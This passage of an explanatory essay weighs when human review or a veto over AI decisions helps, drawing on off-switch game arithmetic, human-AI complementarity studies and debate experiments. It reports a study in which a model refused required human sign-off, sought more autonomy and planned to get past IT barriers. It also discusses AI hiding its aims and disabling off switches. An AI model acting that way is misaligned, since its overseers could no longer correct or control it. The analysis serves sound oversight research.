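Stopping human review of each case is a much smaller step than giving up human authority over the system. Utah's AI office can end a pilot at any time for any reason. If a patient suffers a severe adverse event, the company has to report it within 24 hours, the AI stops acting alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes engineers as setting direction and owning final approval while Claude writes about 80% of Anthropic's merged code.

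Most of the arguments above support only the smaller step. Dawes wanted people to choose what went into the formula. Lobel wants public authorities to verify what AI can do before anyone relies on it. A reviewer who worsens individual decisions may still be able to notice that complaints have tripled since the last update and switch back to the old version.

That authority is of little use if the people who hold it can no longer do the work. Utah's plan to return to full physician review is realistic while a pilot covers a few hundred patients, but it would be much harder after ten years without training doctors for the job. In Anthropic's main codebase, the number of changes rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. If people went back to reading them all, at ten minutes each, it would take 5,000 hours a day. The readers would also have to understand the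 code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the company's claim that nobody has a complete mental picture of it.

Defenders of retirement can fairly reply that physicians lose no skill when they stop signing off on recordings they could never read. Physicians do need to stay skilled at reading ordinary recordings, so that they can audit the system and notice when it has gone wrong. An authority could preserve that skill by having them decide a random 2% of ordinary cases before they see the AI's answer. Where later events reveal the truth, these decisions would also show whether the AI really is the better judge. However, some drivers would get a physician's decision that the authority believed to be worse than the AI's, unless the authority let the AI's answer stand and used the physician's only for comparison.

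## The view that people must keep a veto over AI whose aims cannot be verified

Comparing an AI's decisions with a physician's can show which is more accurate, but not what the AI is aiming at. A system might diagnose epilepsy well for years because accurate diagnosis served some other goal, or because training had taught it to behave well whenever someone might be checking. Some people would therefore keep a human veto over the AI, even where it makes better decisions than the person holding the veto.

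### Checking aims and checking competence

A homeowner who knows nothing about wiring can't tell whether an electrician has installed her fuse box correctly. But if he asks for the code to her safe, she can send him away, because she doesn't need to know about wiring to judge his aims.

Likewise, the physician who signs off on bus drivers' diagnoses can't read brain recordings, but she would know something was wrong if the system asked for permission to delete old recordings or recommended suspending every driver who had complained about it.

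A veto only works if bad aims lead to something the reviewer can understand. A single diagnosis will rarely reveal bad aims, because a wrong diagnosis looks the same to the reviewer whether it comes from an honest error or a hidden goal. A pattern across thousands of cases would reveal more, and an auditor is better placed to see it.

### The off-switch game

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once someone has switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would still let a person stop it.

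Their robot wants what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. It can act without asking, for example by disabling its off switch. It can tell her its plan and wait for her answer. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If she always knows whether the plan is good for her, she will stop it exactly when it is bad. Asking is then never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could be good or bad for her.

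Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1. If the AI simply acts, the result is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. If it asks a reviewer who is wrong with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad, the result is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − *q*) − 0.1 × 50 × *q* = 9 − 14*q*

Asking the reviewer therefore improves the average outcome as long as *q* is below 5/14, or about 0.36. A reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time raises the average from 4 to 4.8, even though she errs more often than the AI, whose proposals are good 90% of the time. Only about a fifth of her refusals are justified, which would be a reason to remove her if all mistakes were equally bad. She can still be worth asking here because wrongly refusing a good action loses 10, while stopping a bad one saves 50.

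If the AI improves so that only one action in a hundred is bad, acting is worth 9.4 and asking is worth 9.9 − 10.4*q*, so asking is better only if *q* is below about 0.05. The reviewer who is wrong 30% of the time now lowers the average from 9.4 to 6.8. Her error rate is the same, but a more reliable AI needs a more competent reviewer for review to help. Even a perfect reviewer would add only 0.5 per case, so review is not worthwhile if the time and effort it takes outweigh that gain.

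How competent the reviewer must be also depends on how bad the bad case is:

| Chance the action is bad | Loss if it is | Value of acting | Value of asking | Asking pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 4 | 9 − 14*q* | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 9.4 | 9.9 − 10.4*q* | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 990 | 0 | 9.9 − 19.8*q* | 0.50 |

In the last row, any reviewer who does better than a coin flip is worth asking. A veto is therefore easiest to defend for rare actions that could do enormous harm and hardest for routine ones.

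Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a different pattern of mistakes, in which the person errs less often when more is at stake. Their formula for the chance that she approves an action worth *U* is

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

where a larger β means a worse judge. If β is 10, she approves the +10 action 73% of the time and the −50 action less than 1% of the time. Asking her is worth about 6.5, although she refuses more than a quarter of the good actions.

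That assumption is hard to defend at the final human tier, where a disastrous proposal may look just like a good one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because a toddler couldn't tell what was wrong with the car's driving. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any pattern of human error and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

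### Who decides how likely a bad action is

The off-switch game explains why an AI that aims to help people would accept a veto, but the people who most want a veto worry that its aims may be different. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) explicitly assumes, as its first premise, that the robot's only objective is to fulfil human preferences. An AI with a different objective would judge each move by that objective, and might well prefer to disable the switch.

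Even an AI with good intentions may not defer to people. According to the same paper, a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what a person wants and knows that she is irrational. An AI that is certain its action isn't bad expects no benefit from asking someone who sometimes makes mistakes.

So the organisation has to calculate for itself whether a reviewer is worth having, and enforce the answer. Suppose the AI's proposals have turned out badly in 1% of past cases. On that figure alone, a reviewer would be worth having only if they erred less than 5% of the time. But if the organisation also thinks there is a 9% chance that the AI has a hidden aim that would make this action harmful, the total chance of a bad action is about 10%, and a reviewer who errs 30% of the time is worth having.

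Nobody knows how to measure that 9%, and much of the disagreement comes from different estimates of it. People who put it near zero think a clumsy reviewer spoils good decisions, while those who think it is substantial see her as a safeguard that does little harm. Milli and colleagues' case for letting machines disregard some orders in effect assumes the chance of a hidden aim is zero.

### An AI that plans for the worst

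Uncertainty about how the world works can also give an AI a reason to defer. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that sometimes lets a "mentor", who may be a person, choose its next action.

The agent considers many models of the world and gives each a probability. If it is 95% pessimistic, it selects models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds 95%. It then rates each plan by the worst result any of the selected models predicts, and picks the plan with the best rating. If an unusual dose of a drug scores 0.9 in most of these models but 0 in one, while the standard dose scores at least 0.6 in all of them, the agent gives the standard dose.

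If every plan scores 0 in at least one of these models, the agent hands the decision to the mentor. It also sometimes does so when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than the agent would in its own worst case.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody thought to forbid it. One of the agent's models matches the real world, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. Until the event occurs, no evidence counts against that model, so the agent keeps taking it into account.

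If the mentor is a weak judge, a guarantee that the agent will do at least as well as the mentor is modest, but the agent can do better. In one example, heads earns 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor picks between them by tossing a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

The safety result doesn't require the mentor to be a good judge. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if we could trust the mentor not to stumble into it. A family doctor who sticks to standard prescriptions doesn't need to know that some unusual combination of three drugs is lethal, because she would never prescribe it. She contributes a record of safe behaviour, which requires neither superior expertise nor an ability to spot bad proposals.

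The drawback of this safety is that the result covers good events as well as bad ones, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would probably leave the first dose of a new cure to its mentor. The calculation is also practical only with very simple models of the world. Because the agent asks its mentor less and less often, the result supports a long apprenticeship more than a permanent veto. An organisation would also have to know that its AI worked this way, and it can't assume this about a language model.

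### Microsoft and OpenAI on human control

Two large AI companies have recently taken positions close to this view. In September 2026, Microsoft AI released the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft of rules for its own models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. In the off-switch game, this would mean accepting a payoff of 0 rather than acting without permission. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page document is meant to guide development from 2027, so it is not evidence of how current models behave.

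Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, went further on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to people. As Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. They also think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. On that view, verifying an AI's aims would not by itself remove the need for a veto.

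Their proposal would stop the AI from getting too far ahead of the people who oversee it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. So far this is only a proposal to other companies, and the same post calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Both companies' positions are mainly about human power over whole systems, and neither requires a person to review every case. Most people who want to retire the final tier of human review would also keep that power. The remaining disagreement is over whether someone should also be able to stop individual actions that could do great harm.

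### An AI that argues against its own review

An AI could join the debate about whether people should review it. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained some models on principles from Aristotle's virtue ethics, which encouraged them to pursue excellence and use their own judgment. They trained others to obey human authority. They then placed the models in fictional workplaces, where another AI played a colleague who pressed them to give up some power or freedom.

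One virtue-trained model worked for a law firm, deciding which documents were legally privileged and so had to be kept from the other side. Junior lawyers checked about 2% of its decisions and agreed with about 99.1% of those. A junior partner mentioned a suggestion that a person should check every decision. Asked to argue against this, the model said that checking would hardly change the results because agreement was already so high. It added that checking would take weeks or months longer on one matter with 412,000 documents, and that human reviewers disagree with one another.

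These arguments are respectable and resemble the ones for retiring the human tier, but they don't account for the roughly 3,700 documents (0.9% of 412,000) on which a lawyer might have disagreed. Disclosing even one privileged document can seriously damage a client's case.

The colleague then asked whether the model would comply if the firm required human sign-off. The model replied that it would not, and asked for a written commitment to extend its autonomy. It added that it would press the IT department for a way to get urgent documents past any technical barrier.

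A trustworthy AI with a good record could have made the same opening argument, so it is no evidence about the model's aims. The firm can consider the argument on its merits, using figures it has checked itself. But the firm would be unwise to let the AI talk it out of a check that exists in case the AI can't be trusted. The refusal is better evidence about the model's aims, because the partners are entitled to set the policy even if the model is right about its costs.

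This is one conversation with a model that the researchers had trained towards independence. Its instructions already included the claim that checking every document was impractical. The researchers' score also measured how strongly the model defended its autonomy, whether or not it had good reason to. The example shows that principles most people would admire in a colleague can produce resistance to review, but not how often this happens in systems that organisations use.

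The obedient models resisted less, but they were also more willing to help with harmful requests, such as those involving cybercrime or weapons. If an AI accepts a veto from whoever is in charge, its safety depends on that person.

### When a veto helps

Suppose a reviewer can't distinguish good proposals from bad ones and refuses 30% of both. With the original numbers, the average value falls from 4, the value of acting, to 2.8. When acting is worth more than refusing, a veto helps only if bad proposals tend to look bad to the reviewer.

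An AI with the wrong aims would have a reason to make its harmful proposals look good, so a reviewer may miss far more of them than she does in ordinary tests. It could also submit several versions of the same proposal. If she catches 80% of harmful proposals and judges each version independently, the chance that at least one of five versions gets through is about 67%.

A veto is more useful when refusing a proposal does little harm. Suppose a refusal leaves a patient on an ordinary treatment worth 8, while the AI's proposal is worth +10 or −50 with the original probabilities. Refusing 30% of proposals at random now raises the average from 4 to 5.2. Refusing all of them would raise it to 8, but a rule against the new treatment would do that without a reviewer. A reviewer does better than the rule only if she is wrong less than about 24% of the time.

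A physician needs less skill to veto a dangerous treatment than to choose the right one. If there are ten possible treatments, she doesn't have to know which is best to notice that the proposed one is dangerous. If she vetoes it by mistake, the patient gets the ordinary treatment, not whichever of the other nine she would have picked. A physician who is poor at choosing treatments could therefore still be useful as a reviewer with a veto, provided she can't substitute her own choice.

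That advantage disappears when there is no safe default. If the physician rejects the AI's finding that the bus driver has epilepsy, he keeps driving, and if she rejects its finding that he doesn't, he loses his licence. Either way, rejecting the finding means choosing the opposite answer, so she needs to be as good a judge as if she were deciding alone. The last intensive-care bed is similar, because leaving it empty would be worse than giving it to either patient. An organisation can sometimes create a safe default, for example by putting the driver on paid leave while a second laboratory repeats the test.

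A veto also covers only what the AI proposes. If the AI fails to flag some dangerous drivers, the physician has nothing to veto. To find those drivers, someone would have to audit the cases that the AI decided without her.

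## Whether a human reviewer improves the decisions the strongest model is unsure of

Some of the disagreement over human review is about values, but researchers can test whether reviewers get more of the hardest cases right than the AI would on its own.

Suppose an AI system handles 10,000 yes-or-no cases and escalates 400 to human reviewers. The model would get 60% of the escalated cases right, or 240. The reviewers are 80% accurate on the 100 cases they understand and 50% accurate on the other 300. If they decide all 400, they get 80 + 150 = 230 right, ten fewer than the model. If they decide only the 100 they understand and accept the model's answers on the rest, the total is 80 + 180 = 260, assuming the model is 60% accurate in both groups.

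The same reviewers can therefore lose ten correct decisions or add twenty, depending on whether they can tell when their own judgment is reliable. They don't have to be perfect at this. Each case in which they wrongly trust themselves reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.1 on average, so they still do better than the model if they make this mistake in fewer than 200 of the other 300 cases.

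The gain also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. If the model is 75% accurate on the cases people understand and 55% accurate on the rest, careful reviewers raise the number of correct decisions only to 245. If it is 45% accurate on the cases people understand and 65% accurate on the rest, they raise the number to 275.

### Different mistakes

A person and an AI achieve complementarity when they decide better together than either does alone, which is possible only if they make different mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how much human and AI mistakes differed on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent had behaved suspiciously or whether a statement was true. The human answer to each question was the most common one among three raters, drawn from a pool of 416 online workers.

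This human answer was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Anthropic's model Sonnet. On the items Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time. Human and model errors correlated at 0.41, while the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini correlated at 0.60. A person may therefore give a more independent second opinion than another company's model.

Choosing perfectly between the human answer and Sonnet's would have given an accuracy of 78.0%. That figure overstates people's ability because it includes their lucky guesses. In the 400-case example, if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, reviewers who decide every case will correct 92 of the model's 160 errors and overturn 102 of its 240 right answers. A perfect chooser would keep the 92 corrections and all 240 right answers, getting 332 cases right, even though the reviewers are guessing three-quarters of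 the time. Several of the study's tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would have raised the 78.0% figure too.

Practical rules for choosing between the human and AI answers did much worse. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even when they picked whichever rule scored best on the test data, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better source alone. One reason is that agreement among the raters was a weak sign that they were right. Given one correct and one incorrect human answer, the correct one had more agreement behind it about 64% of the time, where chance is 50%. The equivalent figure for Sonnet's stated confidence was 73%.

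Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which a model scored below 70%, so their results don't show how often people correct models in ordinary work. Other comparisons suggest that models tend to do worse on tasks people find harder. Across 19 language tasks, *HUME* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between human and model scores. In mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) finds a correlation of about −0.5 between the difficulty people assign to a problem and models' accuracy on it.

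*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found much less overlap when people and AI agents answered 500 questions about collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, but there was little agreement in which questions they got right (kappa of 0.06 to 0.24). When only the person failed, they had usually misunderstood a passage. When only the model failed, it was as likely to have missed the passage as to have misunderstood it.

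Gaps in a model's training data could produce cases that are hard for it and easy for some people. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), models answered French quiz questions better than people did on the models' six easiest topics, but worse on the models' six hardest. On the hardest topics, the models scored close to chance even on beginners' questions. Only five people took part, so this is weak evidence at most. None of these studies shows whether experts also get wrong the cases that the strongest models get wrong.

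### When the model is unsure

Two studies come closer to the final human tier because they examined a model's low-confidence cases separately, and they reached opposite results.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI fact-checker assess 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written. The fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. On the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the majority view of several online workers was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the workers decide those 280 raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%.

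*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on a wider mix of questions, including graduate-level science and detecting deception. On the questions where the model was least confident, it was right 37.7% of the time and unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. Across all the questions, the model was wrong and people were right only 8.9% of the time, and the best way of dividing the work between the model and people raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

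One plausible reason for the difference is that a fact-checker can often look up the deciding fact, while a layperson with a hard chemistry question may not know what to look up, or may not recognise the answer if they find it. Jain and colleagues' result also slightly overstates the gain, because they chose the 62% threshold after seeing which thresholds worked best on the same sentences, although a range of other thresholds produced a gain too.

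Both teams also tried giving people help from the AI. In the study by Xu and colleagues, seeing the model's two likeliest answers raised people's accuracy to 38.3%, about the same as the model's, mainly because they adopted its correct suggestions. They didn't become significantly better at catching its errors. Shi and colleagues found something worse. Among raters who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, the share of Sonnet's errors that people got right was 20.6%, down from 36.7%. (They didn't assign raters to the two conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed.)

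Jain and colleagues found that showing raters the web evidence the AI had collected, but not its reasoning or verdict, avoided this problem. Raters did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on the others, and accuracy on the whole set rose to 91.3%. But later, when the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and seeing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

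### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the evidence, and a physician and an AI each look and raise the estimate to 75%. If they have independent evidence, the two opinions together justify 90%. If they are both relying on the same shadow on the same X-ray, the estimate should stay at 75%. People often treat opinions based on the same evidence as if they were independent, a mistake called correlation neglect.

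Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what this mistake does to someone who gets advice from an AI. They start from a general identity:

gain from AI advice = value of the AI's new information − cost of misusing it

The first term is how much an ideal reasoner would gain from the advice, given what she already knows. It can be large even when neither opinion is worth much alone. For example, say a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the physician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one, considered alone, means a 6.5% chance of disease. Flags from both mean an 83% chance if their errors are independent.

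The second term depends on information overlap, λ, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If the AI draws on ten equally useful facts and the physician knows six of them, λ is 0.6. (Error overlap is different, because it concerns which cases the two get wrong.) Amin and colleagues then consider estimating a quantity, such as the severity of an illness, and measure the strength of each source as one divided by the variance of its errors. For a person who treats the AI's advice as wholly independent, the expected squared error is

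1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*², where *T* = *p* + *h* + *a*

Here *a* is the strength of the AI's information, *h* that of the person's own, and *p* that of what was known beforehand. With *p* and *h* both set to 1 and λ to 0.6, their formulas give these errors, where lower is better:

| Strength of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double-counts | Ideal reasoner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 |
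| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.467 | 0.444 |
| 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 |

A person who double-counts makes slightly worse decisions with a weak AI than she would alone. Once the AI's strength passes 0.4, the two together do better than either alone, and once it passes about 1.2, the AI does better without her. If λ is below one half, even a weak AI helps her, and the two should work together until the AI is strong enough to do better alone. If λ is above 0.75 (for these values of *p* and *h*), they should never combine their views, and whichever has the stronger information should decide alone.

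In all of these regimes, the AI working alone eventually outperforms people working with it if they keep misusing its advice. Better models alone don't solve this. A model that learns more from the same pool of information picks up facts the person knows and facts she doesn't in roughly constant proportions, so λ barely changes, though a new kind of sensor could change it.

An ideal reasoner, by contrast, adds something whenever she knows anything the AI doesn't. Automation does better in this model only because people misuse the AI's advice, so training or better design might keep them useful. But even the ideal reasoner adds only 0.003 in the last row, and the model leaves out the cost of her time.

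At the final human tier, the AI has little information about the case, even though it may be very strong in general. That would put the reviewer nearer the top row, where advice does harm. The analogy is loose because the formulas describe average performance across many cases, but an experiment with radiologists found the same pattern.

### Radiologists and an uncertain AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied what information professional radiologists saw when they assessed chest X-rays. Background information about the patient, which the AI lacked, made the radiologists more accurate. The AI's predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, although the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. Moehring explains in an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), that this average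 combines two opposite effects. Seeing the predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

The researchers traced this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading of the same image. Unless people can unlearn these habits, Agarwal and colleagues conclude, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol have since called for clearly separating the AI's role from the radiologist's, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

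The AI in this experiment was an image classifier, which could report a probability but not discuss the case as current models can. Combining two opinions on the same image is still difficult, though. The finding supports giving reviewers of escalated cases the patient's history but not the AI's verdict. This goes further than the heart-sound trial, where doctors gave their opinion first but could change it after seeing the AI's. Giving their opinion first didn't help them.

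### Averages across hundreds of experiments

The radiologists' results were not unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

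The average loss came from tasks at which the AI alone was better than the human alone. On other tasks, the combination tended to outperform both. Tasks that involved making a decision also typically showed losses, while those that involved creating something showed gains. Most of the AI systems in these experiments were older ones that made predictions and couldn't write or reason.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for the studies, read them and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with these better models outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they still did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

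That second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. The individual results varied widely, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. Choosing the better performer after seeing the results also slightly favours it, since some of its lead may be luck. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is some support for dividing the work, although these experiments may have differed in other ways.

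Evidence from medicine is more encouraging. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than groups of only professionals or only models, because people and models made systematically different errors. At the final tier, a hospital could count the reviewer's diagnosis as one vote among several instead of letting it replace the model's.

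These averages combine the cases the AI was unsure of with all the others. If the AI does no better than people on the unsure cases, the 2024 split suggests that human review could improve those decisions even if it makes decisions worse overall.

### Judges who overrule an algorithm

American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial often see an algorithm's risk estimate, and they often disregard its recommendation. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on whether judges should disregard it. Most of this research concerns simple statistical tools such as the Public Safety Assessment, one of the best known, which scores defendants on nine factors.

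As with parole, nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. In 2018, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this by using courts' random assignment of cases to judges who differed in leniency. They estimated that following their algorithm could cut missed court dates and new offences by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%. Judges had particular trouble with risky defendants, releasing those with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with 48%.

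Victoria Angelova and colleagues later studied 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm. The successful judges appeared to use relevant details that it lacked, and were less likely to release defendants whose case files mentioned aggravating circumstances. The others were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of whether someone will miss court or reoffend. Both groups had information the algorithm didn't, but the successful judges knew better which of it mattered.

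A court could use this by limiting overrides to judges with a good record. However, 62 judges is a small sample, and a current language model could read the same case files.

The first randomised trial of such a tool in court tested the Public Safety Assessment in 1,891 cases. Judges followed it 70% of the time, and seeing it made no significant difference to how often they misjudged defendants. The tool's own recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone. Kleinberg's estimates therefore don't apply to every algorithm, so a court has to compare its judges with the tool it uses.

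### The experiment still to run

No study seems to have given experts in the field the cases that a frontier model escalated. Jain and colleagues came closest, but their reviewers were online workers. Xu and colleagues also used online workers, and their model was small. The radiologists were experts, but the AI was a specialised classifier and the cases included ones it had settled.

The licensing authority in the bus driver's case could run such an experiment. It would need 10,000 old brain recordings that were not used to train the strongest available model, from people whose later health is known. The model would diagnose every recording, and the authority would set aside the 400 with the least confident diagnoses.

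Physicians who normally do this work would then diagnose the 400 cases. The authority would randomly assign them to three groups. The first would see only the recording and medical history, the second would also see the evidence the AI relied on, and the third would see all of this and the AI's verdict. Before seeing anything from the AI, each physician would record a diagnosis and say whether she would trust it over the model's. The authority could then compare the model's score with the score when physicians decide every case and the score when they decide only the cases where they said they would trust their own diagnosis over the model's. These last two scores correspond to the 230 and the 260 in the opening example.

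The same physicians should also read 400 randomly chosen recordings that the model was confident about, mixed in with the escalated ones. If the physicians' accuracy fell as sharply as the model's between the confident cases and the escalated ones, that would be good evidence that the escalated cases are harder for both. A second company's model could also diagnose the escalated recordings, to test whether it corrects as many errors as a physician does.

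If the physicians performed like the reviewers in the example, they would correct 32 of the model's errors and introduce 12 new ones in the cases they knew. A trial with 400 escalated recordings would have about an 85% chance of detecting a gain of that size. The authority would have to repeat the trial whenever it changed models, because a new model would escalate different cases.

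## Whether debate and critique bring hard questions within a person's reach

In most of the experiments so far, reviewers saw what one AI had concluded or the evidence it had collected. Several teams have instead shown people a debate between two AI systems, to test whether it helps them judge questions they couldn't answer alone. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for a single answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

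Early results depended on what the judge could see. Julian Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024 found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on tasks where the debaters had no extra information, and debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The debaters in the earlier studies may have helped mainly by quoting the decisive passage. Quoting would be less help to a reviewer at the final human tier who already has the whole file but can't interpret it.

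### Unfamiliar science, two statements at a time

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct recent test with people. The researchers wrote 100 questions about ten developments in science and technology, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each question offered a choice between a true statement and a false one. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest.

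The five experiments involved 507 people. About half held a mistaken belief about the wider topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Each person chose a statement, went through three rounds of argument from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and in most of the experiments then chose again. The researchers also gave the debates to weaker AI judges.

| Judge | Help | Right before | Right after |
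|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement among individuals who read a debate is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), but their accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. If all 92 had guessed, they would have done at least as well about 9% of the time.

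These people also started below 50%, so even random switching would have raised their score a little, but those who were wrong switched more often than those who were right. Of the 54 who began with the false statement, 19 (35%) changed to the true one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the true statement (11%) abandoned it. In consultancy, the figures were 41% and 44%. People who heard only one side were about as likely to give up a right answer as a wrong one, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. After a debate it rose less, from 58 to 68.

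Voting improved accuracy further. After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A simple majority vote was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. If three people are each right 57.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right 61.3% of the time, which would account for most of the gain. By the same arithmetic, 25 people would reach about 78%, but only if they didn't share misconceptions. Under weighted voting, groups in which most members began with the mistaken general belief were right 44.4% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the other groups. Letting people discuss the debate with one another didn't improve accuracy.

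After a debate, people were right more often when they were highly confident. Judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 were correct 75% of the time, compared with 61% of all judgments, though only 28% of judgments were that confident. This is encouraging for reviewers who have to decide when to trust themselves over a model.

The larger AI judges, however, did much better before reading anything than people did after reading, so under the deferral rule no one would have sent these questions to a person. Among the AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2, may have harmed Claude Sonnet 4 (p = 0.068), and left Gemma close to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when it gives the judge information the judge lacks, and the larger models already knew most of these facts. The questions were simple in form, and no outside expert checked the statements.

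### Claims that people already have opinions about

Debate also helped people who had strong prior views. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. GPT-4o argued the cases, citing scientific sources, and the judges could question it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancy sessions.

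Both groups gained about seven points from debate. The sceptics also gained five points from consultancy, so debate's advantage for them could be due to chance. People with mainstream beliefs lost more than seven points in consultancy, often because a consultant talked them out of a correct answer.

That happened partly because the consultant argued for a false answer in about half the sessions. Judges were right 84% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the false one. An AI that chose its own answer would argue for the true one more often. If people responded to it the same way, they would be right more often than the debate judges were, as long as the AI was right more than about 70% of the time. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, although they would reach 90% by simply accepting its answers.

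### Could the reviewer do as well by agreeing?

In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to argue for. This is closer to what a reviewer at the final human tier would see. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confirmation Bias* that new oversight methods should have to outperform open consultancy. They knew of no published test in which any method had done so with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

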